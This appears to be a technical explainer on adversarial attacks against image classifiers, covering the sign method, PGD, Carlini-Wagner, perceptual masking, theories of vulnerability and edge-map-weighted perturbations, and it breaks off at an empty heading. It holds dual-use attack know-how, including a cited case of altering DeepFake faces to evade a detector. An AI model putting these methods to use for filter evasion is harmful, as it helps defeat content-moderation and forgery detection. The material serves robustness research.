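# Adversarial Images That Preserve Edges and Structure: How They Are Made and Judged

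## The task and the basic attacks it starts from

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label, while people would still label it correctly. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original. The best-known attacks produce perturbations that look like faint coloured noise and are unrelated to what the picture shows. Other methods fit the change to the picture's content. Some leave clear sky almost unchanged and mainly alter leaves, fur and outlines, while others make the whole change look like an ordinary photo filter. Most of these methods are older attacks with an extra term or constraint.

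Researchers make adversarial images mainly to test classifiers. Proving that a large network resists every small change is very hard, but a successful attack sets an upper limit on how robust the network can be. A network can resist weak attacks and still fail against stronger ones. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the attacks introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) succeeded against it every time.

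Someone can use the same tools to get a picture past an automatic filter. Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020), in *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, altered DeepFake faces to evade a classifier built to detect them. How subtle such a change must be depends on whether a person looks at the picture before the classifier does.

People who post photographs may also want to keep software from working out what the photographs show. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) describes an attack for this purpose. It divides scene labels into 60 private and 305 non-private ones, and pushes a private scene towards a non-private label. The altered picture must still look good, but viewers normally have no original to compare it with.

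### Pixels, logits and gradients

A colour picture is stored as three numbers for each pixel, giving its red, green and blue values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Attack papers mostly divide these by 255, so values run from 0 to 1 and the smallest change a file can hold, one level, is 1/255. Inception v3, a classifier that many of these papers attack, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. The vector $x$ lists all the numbers in a picture.

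A classifier is a function that turns $x$ into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)_1, Z(x)_2$ and so on. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_d e^{Z(x)_d}}$$

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. An attack succeeds when a wrong class has a higher logit than the right one.

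Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss $L(x,y)$, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ of an image $x$ a high probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is that probability. To adjust the weights, training software computes how a slight change in each one would change the loss. The same calculation for the pixels gives the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that raising that value slightly would raise the loss. An attack by someone who has the whole classifier, and can therefore compute this gradient, is called a white-box attack.

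### Two ways to state the problem

In one version the attacker fixes a budget $\varepsilon$, a limit on the size of the perturbation $\delta$, and looks for the highest loss within it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The double bars stand for a norm, a single number that measures the size of $\delta$. The altered picture $x+\delta$ must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1. This version remains the usual starting point. For example, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) applies it to nine classifiers, both convolutional networks and the newer transformers.

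The other version asks for the smallest change that causes an error at all:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that the label of } x+\delta \text{ is not } y$$

Either version can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular label $t$. Targeted attacks generally need larger changes.

An attack with a fixed budget is naturally measured by its success rate, the share of images that the classifier mislabels after the change. Attacks that keep going until they succeed have a success rate near 100% by design, so they differ in the average size of their perturbations. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) separates attacks on this basis into those that aim only to succeed and those that aim to succeed with the least change. A success rate at one budget can't be compared with an average perturbation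 size from another attack, though papers sometimes set them side by side.

### The sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the budget version in a single step by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. Close to $x$,

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i \delta_i g_i$$

where $g$ is the gradient. Suppose no single value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Each term of the sum is then largest when $\delta_i$ takes the full size $\varepsilon$ and the sign of $g_i$, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

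$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so nearly every pixel value changes by the same amount, whether the pixel is in a blank wall or a hedge.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified limiting the largest single change by pointing to the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards anything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore differences below that. In their photograph example, the label changed at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the file after the classifier's rescaling. Their error rates, however, come from much larger budgets. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, a quarter of the full range, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered handwritten digits. People can still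 read such digits, but the change is easy to see. The precision argument doesn't apply to a budget that large, or to the 8/255 commonly used for photographs, which is eight levels.

### Projected gradient descent

A single large step goes wrong where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, computes the gradient afresh each time, and returns to the permitted region after each step:

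$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\left(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y))\right)$$

When the budget limits the largest single change, the projection $\Pi$ simply clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. The method raises the loss, but its name includes "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss.

Such a procedure might stop at a small peak in the loss when a much higher one is nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which is why testers treat the method as the standard one. The experiments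 used small images, and the researchers acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. They also used the attack during training, so that the network learns from the worst images the attack can find, a method called adversarial training.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner took up the search for the smallest change. The condition "the label must be $t$" is awkward to optimise, since a label jumps from one class to another with nothing in between. They replaced it with a quantity that falls steadily as the attack gets closer to its goal:

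$$f(x')=\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\right)$$

The inner difference is the lead that the strongest rival class has over the target. It drops below zero once the target wins. The constant $\kappa$ decides how far the attack should go on after that. At $\kappa=0$ the image ends up barely across the boundary, while a larger value gives a more confident error. The full attack minimises

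$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'),\qquad x'=\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)$$

over the new variable $w$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of $x'$ lies between 0 and 1 and no clipping is necessary.

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to producing a wrong label relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too low, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too high, the attack reaches the wrong label with a larger change than it needed. When comparing versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner searched for $c$ in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each, whereas the sign method takes only one step.

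Basing $f$ on logits rather than probabilities helps keep the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of the worst. Versions based on probabilities did badly because a confident classifier's probabilities barely change near the original image and then change very quickly near the decision boundary, so a value of $c$ large enough to start the search was, by their estimate, a million times too large later on.

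On 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the attack always succeeded against Inception v3. The average L2 size of the change was 0.32 when any wrong label would do and 0.96 when the attack had to produce a randomly chosen one. The sign method produced the randomly chosen label for only 2% of images. A change of 0.96 spread evenly over the image's 268,203 numbers would move each by less than half a level. Rounding the image back to whole numbers can erase changes this small, so Carlini and Wagner repaired the rounded image one pixel at a time where necessary.

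For untargeted use, Zhang and colleagues write the same idea with the true class in front:

$$\left[\,Z(x')_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z(x')_i+m\,\right]_+$$

The bracket sets negative values to zero, and $m$ is the margin by which another class's score must exceed the true class's score. Once the image reaches that margin, this term is zero and the size penalty pulls the image back towards the original. The search then moves back and forth across the margin, and the attack keeps the successful image with the smallest change.

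### What a norm measures

All these attacks need a figure for the size of $\delta$, and nearly all take it from one family:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, this is the sum of all the changes. With $p=2$, it is the root of the summed squares, the L2 norm. As $p$ grows without limit, only the largest change counts, which gives the L-infinity norm. L0, which does not quite fit the formula, counts the values that changed. These norms give sizes on very different scales. A sign-method perturbation of 8/255 on an Inception-sized picture has an L2 size of about 16, roughly fifty times the Carlini–Wagner average for an untargeted attack.

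None of these norms depends on where in the picture a change falls. Suppose a greyscale photograph shows sky above and trees below. One perturbation shifts 10,000 sky pixels by 6 levels each, some up and some down, so its L2 size is $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 6^2}=600$ levels. Another shifts 2,500 pixels among the leaves by 12 levels each, which also gives $\sqrt{2{,}500\times 12^2}=600$. Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky may differ by a level or two, so the first perturbation appears as grain. Neighbouring pixels in foliage can easily differ by 40, which hides the second perturbation. The foliage change is harder to see, yet it has the same L2 size as the sky change and twice the L-infinity size.

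Even when the total change is fixed, an attacker has a good deal of freedom in how to distribute it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget of existing attacks fixed and limited how much any one value could change. With limits of 32/255 or lower, the attacks kept a median 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. *VeilLens* (2026), a study of privacy protection for photographs, gives two rival attacks the same budget of 8/255 so that they differ only in how they use it.

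Colour causes a similar problem. Bassett and colleagues drew three crosses on a solid blue background, each differing from the background by 0.2 in a single colour channel. Any norm on the red, green and blue values is the same for all three. In CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distance matches perceived difference, they lie about 3, 17 and 77 from the background, and the first is hard to see. A norm can also be large when the visible change is small. Rotating a picture by a degree or so changes a great many pixel values, but hardly anyone notices.

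### Masking

The foliage example shows what vision scientists call masking, in which a busy background raises the contrast that a pattern needs before people can see it. *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing* found that observers needed more contrast to detect a target against a mask of 40% contrast than against one of 15%. Engineers who hide watermarks in pictures have long relied on this effect. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses a map of just-noticeable differences, which estimates the smallest change a person would see at each pixel. The estimate is higher where the picture's brightness varies strongly.

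Edges hide changes less reliably than texture does. Object outlines are simple and familiar and draw the eye at once, which is why *A JND-Based Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding* treats edge, texture and smooth regions separately. Attention can outweigh masking. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people strengthen a change to 288 values in a photograph of a cat until they noticed it. The median change at that point was 62 levels for scattered pixels and 37 for pixels around the eyes.

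### Three different aims

Papers on content-aware attacks tend to run together three aims that call for different tests.

Some attackers want a change that nobody can see. Whether a change is visible depends on the viewer and the viewing conditions, and an attack can make an invisible change without taking edges into account. When Carlini and Wagner limited the largest change to any pixel value, they could give an ImageNet photograph any label they chose by altering only the lowest bit of each value, which no viewer would detect.

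One rule limits changes to places where edges and texture mask them. Bassett and colleagues allow smaller changes in smooth regions, and *IAP* (2025), which alters one patch of a picture, penalises changes more heavily where human vision is sensitive. A perturbation that follows such a rule can still be visible if it is strong enough or falls on a face.

The remaining aim is a visible edit that looks natural and leaves the layout of edges in place. EdgeFool and FilterFool do this by training a small network to imitate a photo filter. Their images may differ greatly from the originals in any norm, but a viewer who notices the difference should take it for ordinary retouching. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) explains that larger changes are appealing because small perturbations fail more often as defences improve, especially when the image must also fool a classifier it was not made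 for.

Such edits are often called "unrestricted", though *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for judging them with human viewers, found that the literature uses the term loosely. An unrestricted edit need not preserve edges. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) counts rotation among unrestricted changes, along with colour and style, and a rotation moves nearly every edge. Conversely, plain noise can leave edges largely intact. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) ran the sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner on a photograph of a panda, and at small perturbations the output of a standard edge detector hardly changed. An intact edge map is therefore not evidence that an attack took the picture's content into account.

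## Why small pixel changes can change a classifier's answer

Changing each pixel value by one level can be enough to change a label, and researchers still disagree about why. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no widely accepted explanation after nearly a decade of research. This matters when fitting a perturbation to a picture's content. Keeping the change out of the sky, or inside the fine detail, rules out some changes an attack could otherwise use, and how much this limits the attack depends on why attacks work.

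### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a classifier that computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. A perturbation adds $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$ to that score. As in the sign method, the largest increase within a budget $\varepsilon$ comes from matching every sign to its weight:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

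Here $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ stays the same for larger pictures, while the increase in the score grows with $n$.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.01 and every value changes by one level, with its sign matched to the weight. The score then rises by

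$$150{,}528\times0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx5.9$$

although each value contributes only about 0.00004. Adding 5.9 to one logit multiplies that class's odds against any class whose logit stays the same by $e^{5.9}$, or about 365.

If each change has a random sign instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the average effect is zero. With every weight at 0.01 in size, one standard deviation of the effect is

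$$\frac{0.01}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.015$$

The aligned change is therefore about $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times as effective as a typical random change of the same size. This is why a classifier can cope with camera noise and still fail against an attack no larger than that noise. Training on random noise helps little for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with two kinds of random noise, and these networks still misclassified 86% and 90% of digits altered by the sign method. The error rate was 89% without noise training and 18% after training on digits altered by the sign method.

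Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a single weighted sum, behaves much like one near any given picture, because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train. When they moved a handwritten 4 step by step along the sign-method direction, the logits followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. This counts against an earlier idea that adversarial images sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals.

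Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the picture's own score grows with $n$ too. If a picture has four times as many pixels and the weights stay the same size, the attack moves the score four times as far, but the score also has to move four times as far to change the answer. They checked this with a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly, both changes come to about 0.16 of the full range per pixel.

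They also built two classes of image that a linear classifier separates perfectly and that have no adversarial images. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. An attack can reach the boundary between the classes only by turning the right half grey, and then people can't tell the class either.

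The formula $\varepsilon mn$ leaves out the size of the scores that ordinary pictures produce. If all the weights in the worked example were positive, a mid-grey picture would score about 750. Logits are usually far smaller than that, so on ordinary pictures the positive and negative contributions must largely cancel. The attack chooses pixel changes whose contributions add up instead. In the black and white images, nothing cancels because all the useful weights have the same sign. A large number of pixels is therefore dangerous only when the absolute values of the weights add up to much more than the scores on ordinary pictures.

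Enlarging a digit also adds pixels without adding much detail. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used image sets designed to isolate the effect of resolution, and found that more pixels made attacks easier. On one set, the mean squared change in an untargeted attack fell from 0.000667 to 0.0000432 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, so the typical change per value fell to about a quarter of its original size. The mean squared change needed for targeted attacks fell proportionally more, from 3.8 times that of untargeted attacks at the lowest resolution to 2.3 times at the highest. The study leaves open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, in real images or in the networks.

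### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

The linear account doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these weights pick up real patterns in the data. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

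They define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to a picture. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps a classifier on ordinary pictures, but a small perturbation can reverse what the feature indicates.

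To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels all look wrong. They relabelled each class as another according to a fixed rule. If the rule changed dogs to cats, for example, they added a faint perturbation to each dog photograph that made an existing classifier answer "cat", and labelled the result "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs. A network that had learned only what people can see would call dogs cats. Instead, the new network classified 43.7% of test photographs correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%.

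In another version they chose each new label at random, and accuracy was higher, at 63.3% and 87.9%. Gabriel Goh, in a published response, found that a little visible information can leak into these random labels and account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem because visible features then point to the wrong class and would lower the score. The 43.7% result is therefore stronger evidence, even though it is lower.

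Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial images from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such images exist, so non-robust features can't be the only reason small pixel changes fool classifiers.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that the patterns should be called features. They extracted non-robust features from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, and trained networks on them. Networks trained with labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy that ordinary pictures give. Those trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture without using labels, reached 7.4%, and those trained to remove noise from pictures reached 14.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to one way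 of training. That limits how much the patterns reveal about the pictures, but it does little to weaken the explanation of attacks, since the classifiers under attack usually learn from labels.

Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set restricted to robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a robust classifier. Li and colleagues' other result challenges their work more seriously. They used AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, to test classifiers trained on such sets, and one kept only 12.4% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, so restricting the training data to robust features doesn't remove the weakness.

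### Fine detail and texture

The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't specify what the feature looks like or where in the picture it lies. Some researchers have looked for such features in terms of spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Clear sky is mostly low frequency, while grain, fur and sharp outlines also contain high frequencies.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. One version of each picture kept the waves below a chosen frequency and the other kept the rest. They show eight pictures whose low-frequency versions look almost the same as the originals to a person. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, mislabelled all eight but correctly labelled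 their high-frequency versions, in which a person can make out very little.

Each of these pictures alone shows a weakness in the classifier, because removing the picture's high frequencies changes the label even though people barely notice the difference. A classifier that needs those frequencies to answer correctly can't be robust to a change of that size.

Eight selected pictures don't show how often this happens, and Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that fine detail is a poor basis for classification. Networks trained only on low frequencies labelled 62% to 77% of ordinary test pictures correctly, depending on the cutoff between low and high frequencies. Networks trained only on high frequencies labelled 9% to 20% correctly, and two of the four did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the high-frequency networks, because the test pictures also contained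 low frequencies, which those networks had not been trained on. In any case, an attacker only needs the classifier to react to fine detail, which can happen even if most of its answers don't depend on that detail.

Classifiers differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) belongs to the same line of research. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured this sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels. They found that each classifier is consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so it is too simple to say that classifiers in general are weak at high frequencies.

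Texture is related to high-frequency detail but distinct from it, since a coarse texture can have quite low frequencies. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture match different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People go by the shape and see a cat. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. The same architecture learned to go by shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered styles.

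This suggests that an attacker may have more success altering fur than altering the outline of an ear, which would suit attacks that hide in busy regions. But the experiment shows only which cue the classifier follows when two strong cues disagree. Covering a cat in elephant skin is an enormous change, so the result can't show that changing the texture by a few levels is enough to change the classifier's answer.

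### Boundaries that lie close to the pictures

Tanay and Griffin's geometric explanation can connect the arithmetic with the fine detail. Photographs occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pictures of a given size. Training fixes the boundary between two classes where there are photographs, but elsewhere the boundary may run in almost any direction. Tanay and Griffin argue that it can therefore run very close to the photographs and still separate them correctly.

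A case with two measurements per picture shows how. Let $u$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let $v$ vary only between −0.05 and 0.05 in both. A classifier that uses the sign of $u$ alone has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every picture. Now let it use the sign of $u+10v$. The extra term moves the score by at most 0.5, so every picture keeps its correct label. The distance from a picture with $v=0$ to the boundary is now

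$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+10^2}}\approx0.1$$

An attacker needs only a tenth of the original change, almost all of it in $v$, a measurement that hardly varies in the data and is unrelated to the class. Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average image, which is 84 degrees here. If $v$ varies little enough, the angle can be arbitrarily close to 90 degrees without reducing accuracy.

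In photographs, fine detail is a natural candidate for $v$, because high frequencies usually have much smaller magnitudes than low ones. Tilting would then explain why perturbations that fool deep networks look like noise. Tanay and Griffin observe that attacks on a linear digit classifier instead look roughly like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7.

Their experiments controlled the tilt through regularisation, a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small. A linear classifier trained with a strong penalty came close to the nearest-average classifier and was hardest to attack. When the penalty was weak, the classifier overfitted the training digits by tilting and became easy to attack. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

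The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin call their picture of a tilted boundary a severe oversimplification. Overfitting also cannot explain all of a deep network's sensitive directions. Ilyas and colleagues showed that a new network could learn from perturbations alone to label photographs it had never seen, so at least some of those directions carry information about the class and are not just accidents of the training set.

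### Features that share the same neurons

Two recent studies look for the cause inside the network. Researchers often treat a feature, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in the space of a network's internal values. A layer with 512 values can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18 computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer of that size, so some directions must overlap. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

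Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading of feature $j$ as

$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

where $h$ holds the layer's values, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its strength. The sum is interference from other features. An ordinary picture activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading of $j$ by 1. This is the linear account again, with features in place of pixels.

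Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in their input. By passing the information through a narrow layer, they could control how much the class directions overlapped and calculate the best attack in advance. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations as this calculation, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer was wide enough for every class to have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input.

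They then turned to vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. One attack changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car". It also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual patterns had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. But the network with the two-dimensional layer labelled only 59% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 89% for the wider one.

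Strong regularisation can make a wide network use only a few of its dimensions, so a narrow layer isn't necessary. In one set of networks, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause the weakness, and accept that other causes may dominate in networks with more room.

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Their evidence for real networks is indirect, because nobody can yet control how much superposition those networks have. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features.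 The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that those versions have less superposition.

They also counted active features under attack. Projected gradient descent raised the number in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 to 351. The sign method raised it only to 128, although it activated more features in earlier stages. Gorton and Lewis attributed the difference to the sign method being a weaker attack. But the sign method also causes many errors, so not all of these errors can require a large increase in active features in the last stage.

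### Pictures that only the classifier recognises

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) compares how attacks affect texture and edges. Its attack reverses the usual one by keeping the perturbation above a minimum size and adjusting it so that the classifier still gives the correct label, even when people can no longer recognise the picture. On CIFAR-10, the attacked ResNet-18's accuracy stayed at 100% throughout.

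Borji compared edges by running an edge detector on both versions of a picture and scoring how well the two edge maps matched. For texture, he compared statistics on which grey levels occur next to each other. Five people also labelled the pictures and were right on 85% of the unaltered ones. The second row of the table converts the L2 distance into the typical change per value.

| L2 distance from the original | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
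|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change per value, in levels | 5 | 12 | 23 | 37 | 74 |
| Edge match | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Texture similarity | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People's accuracy | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |

Texture similarity reaches zero at a distance of 5, where nearly half of the edge match remains. But the study can't show that adversarial attacks work by destroying texture and sparing edges. An ordinary attack on pictures of this size, with a budget of 8/255, has an L2 size of at most 1.7. Only the first column is below that, and there the edge match has fallen slightly more than the texture similarity. The two scores also use different scales, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean the same amount of damage on both.

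The reversed attack also seems to exploit a separate weakness. It fooled an adversarially trained network every time, even though that network kept 45% accuracy under ordinary attacks.

The images show that a classifier's answer can rest on something other than the original texture or a clear set of edges, something people can't use. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues and is hard to explain by texture alone. At distances of 2.5 and above, a vision transformer, a type of network that relies more on shape, did worse than a second convolutional network. Borji had expected it to make better use of the surviving edges.

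### What a restricted change can still use

Now suppose a rule allows an attacker only some changes, such as those at edge pixels or those made of high frequencies. If the loss is close to a straight-line function near the picture, the most that a perturbation of L2 size $\varepsilon$ can add to it is

$$\varepsilon\,\|Pg\|_2\quad\text{instead of}\quad\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $Pg$ is the part of it that the rule permits. If that part holds half of the gradient's squared length, the attack keeps 71% of its effect. If it holds a tenth, the attack keeps 32%.

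The worked example gives the same answer in levels. If the attacker alters only the tenth of the values nearest to edges, and the weights there are of average size, changing each value by one level moves the score by 0.59, compared with 5.9 when every value in the image changes by one level. Changing each value near the edges by ten levels brings the shift back to 5.9, but the L2 size of the perturbation is then 4.8 instead of 1.5. A change of ten levels may well be invisible in foliage, so the attacker can often accept the larger perturbation.

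The linear account therefore predicts that changing only edges or fine detail can be enough to change the classifier's answer, though each of those pixels must change more than if the whole image were altered. The same prediction applies to any other large set of pixels, such as those showing the sky.

Only the frequency account singles out fine detail without a further assumption. The tilting account does so if high frequencies are the directions in which photographs vary least. Attacks support this focus on fine detail, at least against undefended classifiers. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*, penalised changes to low frequencies and still succeeded on 99.94% of CIFAR-10 pictures. They also cite findings that adversarial changes need not be high-frequency, and that low-frequency changes are especially effective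 against defended classifiers.

The success of attacks on fine detail doesn't show that an attacker can change only the edges, because high-frequency grain can also cover smooth areas such as a clear sky. The texture account gives some reason to expect that busy regions matter more than smooth ones, but its evidence comes from very large changes. Non-robust features could lie anywhere in the picture. Superposition concerns directions inside the network. It may explain why perturbations look like noise, since they act on many unrelated features at once, but it gives no reason to expect one part of the picture to matter more than another.

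None of these accounts gives the share of the gradient that falls on edges, so a tester has to measure it for each classifier. It is also unclear whether restricted and unrestricted attacks exploit the same weakness. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack finds whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. If a restriction prevents the attack from using that weakness, it may succeed through another, and a defence that worked against the first may not help.

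## Limiting the change pixel by pixel with an edge map

The simplest way to keep a perturbation out of smooth areas, such as a clear sky, is to measure how sharply the image varies at each pixel and let each pixel change in proportion. These measurements form an edge map. Computing one requires no training and takes a small fraction of the time an attack takes.

### Computing the map with a Sobel filter

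The Sobel filter compares the neighbours on opposite sides of a pixel. It uses two small grids of weights, one for changes from left to right and one for changes from top to bottom:

$$K_x=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_y=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying the 3 by 3 block around a pixel by $K_x$, entry by entry, and adding the products gives $G_x$. The same calculation with $K_y$ gives $G_y$, and the edge strength is $\sqrt{G_x^2+G_y^2}$.

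Take a greyscale patch with sky at level 200 on the left and a dark wall at level 80 on the right:

$$\begin{bmatrix}200&200&200&80&80\\200&200&200&80&80\\200&200&200&80&80\end{bmatrix}$$

For the third pixel in the middle row, $G_x=(1+2+1)\times(80-200)=-480$. The rows are identical, so $G_y=0$ and the edge strength is 480. The fourth pixel also gets 480, and the second gets 0. In a real sky the left and right neighbours might be 199 and 201, which gives a strength of 8. Dividing each strength by the greatest in the picture gives a weight between 0 and 1. If the greatest is 960, the weight is 0.5 at the wall and 0.008 in the sky.

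The Sobel filter misses some texture. In a pattern of one-pixel stripes at levels 100 and 140, every pixel's left and right neighbours are equal, so the edge strength is zero throughout. The standard deviation of each 3 by 3 block, another common measure, is about 19 levels. An attacker who wants to use very fine texture may do better with local standard deviation than with Sobel.

### The one-step attack

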